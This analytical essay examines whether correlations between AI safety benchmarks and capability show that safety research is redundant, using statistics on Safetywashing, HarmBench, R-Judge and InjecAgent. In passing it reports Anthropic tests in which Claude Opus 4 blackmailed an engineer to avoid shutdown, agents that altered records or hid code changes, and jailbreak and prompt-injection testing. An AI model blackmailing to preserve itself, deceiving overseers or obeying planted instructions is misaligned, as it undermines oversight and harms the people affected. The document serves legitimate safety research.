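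Gringras's main outcome was a possible side effect of safety training. The benchmark presents the same clinical problem, such as how to taper off a sedative with only ten days of pills left, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. Each answer is scored with a physician's guide on how much essential information it leaves out, and the outcome is the difference between the scores for the patient's and doctor's versions. Gringras expected this gap to grow with safety training. He excluded GPT-5.2, as planned, because it often returned empty answers. Among the other five models, the rank correlation between safety training and the gap was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.79 to 0.85. With five models, only a correlation of about 0.9 or more would have been statistically significant. The result does not support the predicted relation, but it is compatible with a strong one in either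 direction.

The gap is also not the kind of safety score that the redundancy argument concerns. A closer match in the same study is the score for dangerous advice that a model actually gives. Gringras's published averages for all six models have a rank correlation of 0.77 with his effort ranking, when less dangerous advice counts as safer. That is the direction one would expect if effort works, but the evidence is weak. A correlation this high would arise by chance about one time in 20, and the test was not planned. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the answers, including its own. And if the models ranked highest for effort are also the more capable ones, capability could explain this correlation, just as effort could explain the capabilities correlation.

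One can also look for differences between developers in the scores themselves, instead of ranking the developers beforehand. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a wide set of benchmark results. It found a large general component and a smaller one of borderline significance, which was named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score high on the smaller component tend to be good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. This suggests that a developer's choices can produce a recognisable pattern of strengths and weaknesses that a single capability score misses. But the benchmarks measure capability, so this pattern is not a measure of safety effort.

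Attacking models gives more direct evidence about their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, and its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. According to Computer Weekly, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models could complete just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and now complete 50% on average. Safeguards and capability therefore improved over the same period, as either explanation would predict.

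Differences between models of the same date are more informative. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break and others' take about five hours. The speaker attributes improvement to "effort and investment, not model capability primarily". The tenfold spread fits that view better than an explanation based on capability alone. However, the latest models are not all equally capable, and the hours measure how well the safeguards held, not how much the developer invested in them. The speaker also saw progress mostly in closed models and much less where attackers can change a model's weights directly, and all 26 chat models in the panel of Ren and colleagues have open weights.

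## Post-training applied on purpose

Safety work can affect the correlation even if every developer does the same amount of it. The correlation can then stay the same, appear from nothing or vanish, depending on which models the work helps most. Three invented techniques show how. In each example, C is the capabilities score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the panel. The safety score S also includes a random error, unrelated to C, with a standard deviation of 5. If S rises by b points per unit of C, the correlation between S and C is

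b / √(b² + 5²).

| What the technique does | Score without it | Score with it | Correlation without it | Correlation with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 30 points to every model | 20 + 10C | 50 + 10C | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Turns capability into safety | 20 | 20 + 12C | 0 | 0.92 |
| Brings every model up to a target of 90 | 20 + 10C | 90 | 0.89 | 0 |

These are Pearson correlations. If C and the error are normally distributed, the rank correlations are the same to two decimal places.

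### The same gain for every model

A technique that adds 30 points to every model leaves the slope at 10, so the correlation is 10/√125 = 0.89 with or without it. Capability explains why some models score higher than others, but 30 of the average model's 50 points come from the technique.

Scaling could in principle produce the same 30-point gain, but only by raising a model's capability by three standard deviations. Among the 26 chat models Ren and colleagues studied, that is about the distance from Qwen1.5 1.8B to Llama 3 70B. Research that produces such a gain without the extra scale is not redundant just because scaling would eventually have produced it too.

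Temperature tuning, a way of improving calibration, comes close to this in practice. A language model gives each possible answer a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature tuning first divides the raw scores by a constant, which can reduce overconfidence without changing which answer is most probable. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ren and colleagues report that tuning cut the mean calibration error of their chat models from 39% to 18% and helped all of them roughly equally. In the other version, the correlation between calibration and accuracy on MMLU is 20.1% before tuning and −8.2% after. With 26 models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The correlations alone don't show that the error more than halved.

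### Capability turned into safety

Now suppose that all models score about 20 without the technique, however capable they are, and about 20 + 12C with it. The correlation with capability rises from 0 to 12/13, or 0.92. Refusal training could work like this if stronger models learn more from the same examples. This formula lowers the scores of models with below-average capability, but if the technique also added 30 points to every model's score, nearly all of them would improve and the correlation would be the same.

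The released models' safety scores depend on both capability and the technique, although a reader who saw only those models might conclude from the 0.92 correlation that capability produces safety. A model with C = 2 scores 44 on average. It would score 20 without the technique, and also 20 with the technique but only average capability. The extra 24 points require both, so no separate share of them can be credited to capability. The claim of redundancy is about what would happen without the technique, and without it all 24 points and the correlation disappear.

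Image classifiers are a real example. The PGD attack makes tiny, calculated changes to an image's pixels so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ren and colleagues found that standard classifiers all did poorly against such attacks, including those that were most accurate on ordinary images. Classifiers did better after adversarial training, which means training on images altered in this way. Among classifiers with strong adversarial training, accuracy correlated strongly with robustness.

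The other version of the paper gives a correlation of −41.8% between ordinary accuracy and robustness to PGD, also among adversarially trained classifiers, but many of these had much weaker adversarial training. The correlation probably reversed because heavier adversarial training makes a classifier more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, so a panel that mixes light and heavy training will tend to show a negative correlation. Among classifiers with similar training, the more accurate ones can still be more robust.

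### Training until a target is met

Developers also test models before release and can keep training the ones that fall short. Suppose models score 20 + 10C before safety training, each unit of safety training adds one point, and every developer trains its model until it scores 90 on the developer's own tests. The error is now the difference between a model's scores on those tests and on the public benchmark. A model one standard deviation below average in capability starts at 10 and needs 80 units of training. An average model needs 70 units, and a model one standard deviation above average needs 60.

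All three models score 90, apart from the error, so the correlation with capability is 0. Yet an extra unit of capability would add 10 points if the amount of training stayed fixed, and without the training these models would score 60 to 80 points lower.

Developers will rarely close the whole gap between the untrained score and the target. If they close a fraction k of it, the slope is 10(1 − k), and the correlation falls as the training gets more thorough:

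| Share of the gap closed | Average score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 55 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 76 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 83 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 90 | 0 |

Closing four-fifths of the gap brings the correlation below 40%, the threshold for a low correlation. If capability instead makes untrained models less safe, with scores of 20 − 10C, the correlation starts at −0.89 and rises to 0 as developers close the gap. A correlation near zero can therefore occur whether capability improves safety, reduces it or has no effect.

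Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that this is a general feature of control systems, which hold some quantity steady against outside disturbances. For example, cold weather cools a house and the heating warms it, but a good thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the room's temperature correlates with neither the weather nor the fuel burned. The fuel burned correlates strongly with the weather, even though the weather affects it only through the room's temperature. Many methods of causal analysis assume faithfulness, which means that if one quantity affects another, the two will be correlated. Kennaway concludes that these methods do not apply to control systems.

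Even a perfect record of how much safety training each model received might not solve the problem. In the example, the amount of training is exactly 70 − 10C, so a regression that includes both training and capability cannot separate their effects. It could if developers aimed at different targets, because models of equal capability would then get different amounts of training.

*Teaching Claude why* describes how Anthropic changed its safety training because of test results. The tests put a model in a fictional scenario where it can do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic tested for alignment during training, and the tests revealed several problems, including this behaviour. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic decided that its safety training needed to improve and made significant changes.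 It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score, meaning that it never resorts to blackmail in these tests.

Greater capability probably doesn't explain the improvement, because Haiku models are small and Opus models are much larger. The training's effect on the correlation depends on which models are in the panel. If the panel includes only the models with perfect scores, the correlation can't be calculated because the scores don't vary. If it also includes earlier Claude models, the later ones would mostly be both more capable and safer, so the training would help create a positive correlation.

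A perfect score on one set of tests doesn't show that the models behave well everywhere. Anthropic has since reported other failures in simulated deployments, such as agents that altered records or hid a code change. It hopes developers will measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The company still regards the underlying problem as unsolved, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### From base models to chat models

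Nobody has published scores for the panel of Ren and colleagues with and without one particular safety technique. But all the chat models in it have a base counterpart of the same size, and only one base model, Yi 9B, has no chat counterpart. If post-training turns capability into safety, the correlation should be higher among the chat models. These are some of the results in the appendix to the paper:

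| Test | What earns a higher score | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | Not carrying out a harmful request | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | The same, under prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| CyberSecEval 2, MITRE | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −19.6% | 40.4% |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions, such as a word count | 16.6% | 57.8% |
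| CyberSecEval 2, Instruct | Writing code without known security flaws | −48.9% | −85.8% |
| Toxigen | Recognising hate speech | 56.0% | 30.7% |
| WMDP, all subjects | Wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge | −90.6% | −88.6% |

(The correlations of −0.25 and 0.55 for the MITRE task come from the NeurIPS version, which has a smaller panel of 24 base and 22 chat models.)

The first four correlations are between 41 and 60 percentage points higher among the chat models. The largest shift for any of the 12 capability benchmarks is 23 points, for MATH, and safety training is unlikely to have caused it. If the two panels were independent samples, the HarmBench and MITRE shifts would be about 2 to 2.5 standard errors, and the IFEval shift about 1.6. The panels are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the HarmBench results,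 which show the same pattern in both versions of the paper.

But chat tuning does not raise the correlation on every test. The correlation's fall for Instruct is as large, measured in standard errors, as its biggest rise on HarmBench. On BBQ Ambiguous, a test of stereotyping, the correlation falls from 30.8% to −37.3% in one version of the paper and rises from 25% to 29% in the other, so a single shift can be unreliable. A co-author wrote in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that the difference between base and chat models was "smaller and less consistent than we expected".

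HarmBench's categories give some evidence that refusal training in particular caused its shifts. These are the correlations for direct requests:

| Category of request | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | −58.0% | −9.3% |
| Cybercrime | −59.0% | −19.5% |
| Harassment | −46.6% | −15.8% |
| Other harmful acts | −54.3% | 7.3% |
| Illegal activity | −47.1% | −9.8% |
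| Misinformation | −53.9% | −38.7% |

All six categories have similar correlations among the base models, but among the chat models the correlation for misinformation differs from the other five. It is also the most negative among chat models under each of the three kinds of jailbreak that Ren and colleagues tried. A general change in how models respond to prompts would probably have affected all six categories similarly. More plausibly, developers trained their models harder to refuse requests about weapons than requests for misleading articles, which resemble ordinary requests for help with writing. This is an inference from the pattern, and nobody has tested it on these models.

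The figures don't show whether the training moved models towards a target or used a technique that helps capable models more. Either would bring a negative correlation up towards zero, as happened on HarmBench. The positive MITRE correlation fits the second explanation better, because training to a target would not take the correlation past zero. But with 26 models, a correlation of 40.4% is only just distinguishable from zero.

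The correlation with capability can also fall while models improve. Ren and colleagues found that when models answered TruthfulQA's questions in their own words, chat models were generally more truthful than base models, but the correlation was lower among chat models (55%) than among base models (73%). The scoring rule matters because it counts the answer "I have no comment" as truthful. In the other version of the paper, the score that also requires informative answers has a higher correlation among chat models (72.9%) than among base models (49.6%).

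### Why base models are a poor control group

Chat tuning teaches models to be helpful as well as to refuse. This is clearest on IFEval, where the correlation with capability rose by 41 points even though following instructions about word count has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests. Training for helpfulness alone would probably make capable models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Comparing base and chat models could therefore understate the effect of refusal training, because helpfulness training may work against it.

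Base models also respond to test prompts differently because they have learned to continue text. A base model may follow a request for malware with another request or a forum discussion about malware. HarmBench gives credit for any reply that doesn't carry out the request, so a weak base model can look safe by producing nonsense. Some of the −65.5% correlation among base models probably reflects the stronger models' greater ability to produce a usable answer.

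Multiple-choice tests have less of this problem, because researchers can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answers. For the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues also start the prompt with a few ordinary questions and answers, which show a base model the format.

Tuning can also change the capability ranking. Qwen1.5 72B has a higher capabilities score than Qwen1.5 32B among base models (2.14 against 1.91), but a lower one among chat models (0.76 against 0.93). A benchmark's correlation with capability can therefore differ between the base and chat panels even if tuning doesn't change the safety scores.

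Finally, a base model may already have had some safety work. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changes to pretraining improved alignment in models that then went through post-training. Average performance on general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, although factual knowledge and instruction following showed little decline. If developers adopt such methods, their base models' scores will already include part of the effect of safety research. Because the method improves safety but slightly lowers capability, it could also reduce the correlation in a panel where only some models were trained with it.

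### Raising the correlation as a research goal

In the NeurIPS version, Ren and colleagues sort safety tasks into three classes. Tasks that improve with scale correlate positively with capability. Tasks that improve with tuning, such as the MITRE task, have a safer correlation in some kinds of model than in others, usually in chat models rather than base models. Scaling has not solved the rest.

The middle class is awkward for the claim of redundancy. If a task is in it, a rising score among chat models depends on how developers trained them, and scaling up base models would not have produced the same trend. Toxicity would be an example, since Ren and colleagues credit learning from human feedback with tying lower toxicity to scale. (Whether someone else would soon have developed the method is a separate question.)

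The paper's own figures are a weak test of that claim. Toxigen, the toxicity dataset in the appendix, has a lower correlation with capability among chat models than among base models. But Toxigen tests how well a model detects hate speech, which can change without any change in how often the model writes it. The paper credits human feedback on the basis of earlier research that it cites.

Ren and colleagues recommend that new training methods raise the correlation, ideally to a high level for all relevant safety properties, and that new benchmarks have low correlations. These recommendations are compatible because they apply at different stages. Researchers should first look for a problem that scaling isn't solving, which will tend to have a low correlation, and then find a training method that makes scaling solve it.

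If safety researchers succeed and developers adopt their method, the benchmark will end up highly correlated with capability. Someone who looks at the correlation only then could conclude that scaling would have solved the problem without the researchers, even though their work produced the correlation. To rule this out, one would need the correlation from before the method spread, or the current correlation among models trained without it.

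The correlation alone would be a poor measure of success. A method that adds 30 points to every model would get no credit, and training that brings every model up to a high target would count as a failure because the correlation falls. A method could also raise the correlation by making weak models less safe. In the other version of the paper, Ren and colleagues avoid most of these problems by proposing to judge a technique by how much it improves safety scores as well as by how strongly it makes them correlate with scale.

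### Benchmarks that need no tuning to correlate

For some benchmarks, post-training is a weak explanation of the correlation with capability because most of the correlation is already present among base models. ETHICS has a correlation of 70.3% among base models and 82.2% among chat models, and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has correlations of 69.7% and 81.2%. Both benchmarks mainly test whether a model can pick the right answer, which a model can plausibly learn in pretraining without help from safety researchers. Nonsense replies from base models are also less of a problem here, so the base-model correlations are easier to trust than those for HarmBench.

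Tuning may still have made some difference. Ren and colleagues report that TruthfulQA accuracy rises more steeply with capability among chat models (a slope of 38.2) than among base models (30.8). Taken at face value, these figures imply that about four-fifths of the slope is present before chat tuning. The comparison is approximate because they calculated the capabilities scores of base and chat models separately. It also leaves out any gain that tuning gave all models equally.

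MT-Bench is better evidence for redundancy because we can compare its scores as well as its rankings. It rates the quality of whole conversations, which chat tuning is supposed to improve, and its correlation with capability among base models is 64.2%. Yet Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models outscored many of the chat models, so greater capability was enough to make up for the lack of chat tuning on this benchmark.

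## How the choice of models and scores changes the correlation

The correlation between safety scores and capability depends on the models tested and the scoring rule, as well as on the benchmark. Testing different models, or scoring the same answers differently, can make a strong correlation weak or change its sign. The argument that safety research was redundant relies on safety scores rising with capability, so this pattern needs to hold under other reasonable choices of models and scoring rules.

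### Small panels

Wang and colleagues added models to their audit in stages, and some of the correlations changed a great deal as they did. R-Judge, one benchmark in the audit, tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are safe. One R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. R-Judge also appeared to trade off against AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but that correlation went from −0.64 across seven models to 0.02 across 18.

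Chance can easily produce a trade-off like that among seven models. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would show a correlation that strong about as often.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the correlation of 0.85. With nine models and no underlying relationship, a correlation that strong would occur less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculated many correlations, so a few extreme values are unsurprising, but the first nine models may also have differed from later ones.

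Suppose a researcher observes a correlation of 0.40, the level below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low. The range of true values compatible with it depends on the size of the panel:

| Models in the panel | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.51 to 0.89 |
| 18 | −0.08 to 0.73 |
| 26 | 0.01 to 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.10 to 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |

(These intervals treat the models as independent and are slightly too narrow for rank correlations.)

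Among the audit's original 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. After Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models, the correlation was −0.16. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, which includes zero, so even 40 models are too few to show that the correlation changed, or that developers had largely fixed the problem.

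The new models came in two batches, with a correlation of 0.54 among the first six and 0.01 among the next 13. Before collecting the second batch, the researchers predicted in writing that the overall correlation would fall between −0.20 and 0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but its interval included −0.44. They also drew subsets of the larger panel with the same mix of organisations as the original 21 models. The median correlation in these subsets was −0.17, so the mix of organisations alone does not explain the change. The newer models may really be different, but the data do not establish that.

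### Related models

The intervals in the table are too narrow for real panels because many of the models are related. The 26 chat models that Ren and colleagues tested come from only eight developers. Eight are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes, and five are Llama models. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so an eighth Qwen model adds less information than the first model from a new developer.

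A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that two models from the same developer have a correlation of p with each other on capability and q on safety, and that models from different developers are unrelated. If n is the number of models and m is the number from each developer, the panel is worth about

n² / (n + pq × (sum of m² − n))

independent models when one tests for a relationship between capability and safety. For this panel the sum of m² is 120. If p and q are both 0.5 (an invented figure), the 26 models are worth 676/(26 + 0.25 × 94), or about 14. If models from the same developer were identical, they would be worth fewer than six.

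With 14 independent models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 50% to be statistically significant, compared with 39% for 26 models. The MITRE refusal task's correlation of 40.4% would therefore be significant with 26 independent models but not with 14. The correlations above 80% are far above both thresholds.

In an ordinary bootstrap, a researcher draws many random samples of the models, with some repeated and others left out, to see how much the correlation varies. Wang and colleagues resample whole developers instead, which keeps related models together. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm's correlation with jailbreak resistance was 0.72 across 19 models, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 from resampling developers. This correlation was 0.59 higher than AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The interval for that difference was 0.07 to 1.10 when they resampled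 models, but its lower end reached zero when they resampled developers.

The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm is 0.02, but leaving out one developer's models at a time gives values from −0.22 to 0.39. The trade-off seen earlier in seven models was unreliable, and the near-zero correlation that replaced it is not very stable either.

### Two scores from the same answers

R-Judge contains 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe and 270 harmless. Its official score is F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model calls unsafe, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

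F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a hit is an unsafe record that the model calls unsafe. Harmless records count only when the model gets them wrong. Specificity does the opposite. It is the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless, and it ignores the unsafe ones.

A program that always answered "unsafe" would have perfect recall and a precision of 301/571, so its F1 would be 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although they can partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. The table compares this program with four of the models. Except for o3-mini's F1, the models' recall and F1 figures are calculated from their published specificity and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity).

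| Model | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama 3.1 8B labels almost every record unsafe, while o3-mini rarely flags safe records but misses nearly half of the unsafe ones. The two models have the same F1, but their specificity scores are near opposite ends of the scale.

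Across 20 models, MMLU has a correlation of 0.76 with F1 and 0.16 with specificity. This contrast is much more stable than the small-panel results. When Wang and colleagues leave out any one organisation's models, the correlation stays between 0.72 and 0.82 for F1 and between 0.04 and 0.32 for specificity.

They explain the gap by noting that F1 includes recall and specificity does not, but this is only part of the explanation. Recall alone has a correlation of just 0.40 with MMLU, while balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, reaches 0.71. Recall and specificity both depend on how well a model tells safe records from unsafe ones and how readily it says "unsafe". A model that says "unsafe" more readily has higher recall and lower specificity. Averaging the two largely cancels this effect and leaves the ability to tell the records apart, which one would expect to improve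 with capability.

R-Judge would therefore count as a benchmark that mostly tracks capability if the reported score is F1, but as one that scaling is not solving if the score is specificity. Either choice can be reasonable. A developer that wants a monitor to catch every dangerous action cares about recall, and one whose staff must investigate each alarm also cares about specificity.

Researchers also have to decide how to score invalid outputs. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack on 32% of those. Its score is 12% if all invalid outputs count as successful attacks and 74% if they all count as safe.

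Less capable models tend to produce more invalid outputs, so how a benchmark scores those outputs affects its correlation with capability. Across the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues publish figures, the correlation with capability, as measured by GPQA, is 0.56 when invalid outputs count as successful attacks, 0.30 when they are left out and 0.23 when they count as safe. Only the first of these is above 0.40.

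The way researchers measure capability matters too. In an appendix to the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ren and colleagues recalculate the capabilities score from maths benchmarks alone, from knowledge benchmarks alone and from common-sense benchmarks alone:

| Safety benchmark | Maths | Knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE (language questions with typos and altered wording) | 37.0% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
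| TruthfulQA MC1 | 61.1% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 31.1% | −2.3% | 36.3% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −68.6% | −57.5% |

TruthfulQA and sycophancy each have a fairly strong correlation that keeps the same sign in all three columns. AdvGLUE has a low correlation with maths and a high one with knowledge, so whether it "tracks capability" depends on which capability is meant.

### Two versions of one paper

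For most benchmarks, the NeurIPS version of *Safetywashing* and the preprint, the paper's other version, report similar correlations. Sycophancy in chat models, for example, is at −0.73 in one and −66.8% in the other. But for two benchmarks the signs disagree:

| Score, chat models | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI, power-seeking | −46.1% | 46% |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | −53.0% | 55% |
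| MACHIAVELLI, utility | −49.9% | 48% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | 29% |

MACHIAVELLI measures how much models seek power and harm others while playing text adventure games. Both versions of the paper treat higher scores as safer, so the preprint's figures, taken literally, mean that more capable models seek more power. In the NeurIPS version, however, Ren and colleagues conclude that power-seeking decreases with scale.

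The choice of models can't fully explain the difference between the two versions' correlations. The NeurIPS version lists 22 chat models, and the preprint adds Mixtral 8x22B, DBRX, Falcon 180B and the smallest Qwen1.5. The first three are among the six most capable models in the larger panel, and the small Qwen is the least capable, so these four affect the correlation more than four average models would. They would lower it most if the three strong models were the least safe of all and the weak one the safest. Even then, if the other 22 kept their order, MACHIAVELLI's power-seeking correlation would fall from 0.46 to about −0.11 and BBQ's from 0.29 to about −0.21, neither of which is as low as the preprint's figure.

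The capabilities scores also differ slightly, because the NeurIPS version uses 14 capability benchmarks and the preprint uses 12. This difference is unlikely to have caused the change in correlation, because it should have changed the other safety benchmarks' correlations too.

For MACHIAVELLI, the most likely explanation is that Ren and colleagues reversed the scores in one version of the paper and not in the other. All three correlations have nearly the same size in both versions but opposite signs. In the NeurIPS version they plot power-seeking as a "negated score", so they evidently reversed it there. If they left it unreversed in the preprint, both figures show that more capable models seek less power. But they state in the preprint that they redefined metrics so that higher is safer, and they do not explain how they applied this to MACHIAVELLI. A mistake in the direction of the scores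 is therefore probable but not established.

A reversed score explains BBQ Ambiguous less well. Its two correlations differ more in size, and among base models the correlation is positive in both versions, so the authors would have had to reverse only the chat models' scores. They may instead have used different scoring rules. The ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer, and a researcher can score how often a model declines to guess or how far its guesses follow stereotypes. Neither version's main text specifies which score the authors used. The cause of the disagreement is still unknown, but the experiment code linked in the preprint might show it.

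A smaller inconsistency appears within the NeurIPS version. For what appears to be the same category of HarmBench requests, Ren and colleagues report a correlation among chat models of 0.08 in a chart and 0.24 in a table. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the discrepancy hardly affects their conclusions. The sign of the MACHIAVELLI correlation matters more, because it determines whether scaling appears to reduce or increase power-seeking.

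### Models that were never released

A panel of released models leaves out those that developers decided not to release. For example, a developer might train its most capable model yet, find in internal tests that it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and shelve it. Outside researchers would not have that model's scores.

If developers withhold the models that do worst on safety tests, a study of released models can underestimate how strongly capability and safety are correlated. Suppose capability makes models less safe, with a correlation of −0.60 among all trained models, and developers release only the safer half. If capability and safety are both normally distributed, the correlation among released models is about −0.41. It is weaker because the withheld models include many that were both capable and unsafe.

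Cutting off the unsafe end can also create a positive correlation from nothing if developers hold more capable models to a higher standard. They have a reason to, since a more capable model could do more damage. In this invented example, developers train three models at each level of capability, and the safety scores are the same at every level:

| Capability | Scores of trained models | Score needed for release | Scores of released models | Average of released models |
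|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40, 60, 90 | None | 40, 60, 90 | 63 |
| Medium | 40, 60, 90 | 50 | 60, 90 | 75 |
| High | 40, 60, 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 |

The correlation between capability and safety is exactly 0 among the nine trained models but 0.48 among the six that were released. This difference comes entirely from the developers' decisions about which models to release, not from any effect of capability on safety, and those decisions depend on having safety tests.

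Leaving out a single model can noticeably change the correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.40 across 26 released models, and a developer withheld another that was more capable than all of them and would have scored lowest on the safety benchmark. Including it would lower the correlation to 0.25. The effect would vary by benchmark, because a model that exceeds its authorised scope may still reliably refuse harmful requests or score well on TruthfulQA.

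Researchers can test how sensitive a result is to missing models. Two models in the audit had no usable AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible scores for them, in steps of 0.01. The correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, originally 0.72, stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But when they gave both models a high safety score of 0.90, the interval from resampling developers widened to include zero. The same check is harder for models that were never released, because outsiders usually don't know how capable they are or how many exist.

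Selection in which models get released is probably a smaller problem for the older, open models in Ren and colleagues' panel than for panels of the newest models. There is no public record of how many models the eight developers trained but didn't release, so nobody can measure how much this selection affects those correlations either.

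## When a high correlation does suggest redundancy

Despite its problems, the correlation can help safety researchers choose what to work on, which they have to do long before anyone can run a full experiment. If stronger models reliably do better on a benchmark, that is a reason to work on something else.

### The Bitter Lesson

Ren and colleagues base this advice on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay about AI research in general by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton argued that over 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but the system that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems with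 hand-coded knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because building in knowledge always helps in the short term, while the extra computing power becomes available shortly after a typical project ends.

Ren and colleagues argue that if a benchmark captures a safety property well and its scores rise with capability, the property will probably improve in later models even if current models struggle with it. Suppose a team can spend a year on one of two problems. Next year's larger models will solve the first anyway, so the team can bring that solution forward by a year at most. Its work would make a more lasting difference on the second problem, which scaling will never solve.

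This argument gets stronger as safety effort gets scarcer. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* warns that safety researchers may have only a small compute budget once AI systems automate AI research, and argues against spending it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

Measuring the correlation is also better than guessing. Ren and colleagues collect plausible arguments on both sides of whether scaling will make models robust to misleading inputs. One argument is that a superintelligent system surely wouldn't fall for simple tricks, and another is that even people fall for optical illusions. Neither would have predicted the measured results, which are mixed. ANLI, a test of logical inference built from examples that fooled earlier language models, has a capabilities correlation of 81.5% among chat models, while resistance to three kinds of jailbreak has correlations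 between −28% and −43%.

### A forecast is not a verdict

The advice depends on a forecast that assumes developers will keep using roughly today's techniques. Ren and colleagues limit the forecast to "the current mainstream class of models" in the preprint, and in the NeurIPS version they limit it to what capability gains will solve "using current methods". The chat models in their panel had all gone through post-training, so the forecast is that scores will keep rising if developers build more capable models and keep post-training them.

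Calling the research behind that post-training redundant means claiming that the results would have been the same without it. A health department may correctly forecast that measles will stay rare without new research as long as children keep getting the vaccine, but that doesn't make the research that produced the vaccine unnecessary. Similarly, a forecast that assumes continued post-training cannot show that post-training research was unnecessary.

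Sutton calls researchers' attempts to build their own ways of thinking into machines "a colossal waste" of their time. But he had seen systems that relied much less on human knowledge beat those that relied on it heavily. A correlation across post-trained models doesn't allow a similar comparison, because it includes no models without post-training. The closest equivalent is MT-Bench, where some base models outscored many chat models.

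The essay also doesn't imply that bigger computers are enough for progress, because researchers had to develop the search and learning methods that use them. Learning from human feedback is arguably one of these methods, since it trains a model from examples and ratings instead of hand-written rules. By Sutton's account, building in knowledge helped until scaling overtook it, so safety research that scaling later overtakes may have been useful in the meantime.

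The forecast can fail if the benchmark doesn't measure the property people care about, as *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledges in a footnote. For example, TruthfulQA's correlation of 81.2% would suggest leaving truthfulness to scaling. But on the later MASK benchmark, models trained with more compute were more accurate and less honest, so scaling seems to solve only part of the problem.

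### How far the correlation should change one's mind

The correlation can still be evidence of redundancy without proving it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It starts with a prior, which is the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. For a high correlation,

P(redundant | high) = P(high | redundant) × P(redundant) / P(high),

where P(high) is the overall probability of seeing a high correlation, whether or not the research was redundant.

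Suppose the prior is 50%. A high correlation would appear 90% of the time if the research was redundant, and 70% of the time if it was necessary but every developer had adopted the results. The probability of redundancy is then

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.56.

So the high correlation raises it only from 50% to about 56%. If necessary research would produce a high correlation just 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 75%. Other priors give these results:

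| Prior probability of redundancy | Result if necessary research gives a high correlation 70% of the time | Result if it does so 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 43% |
| 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 80% | 84% | 92% |

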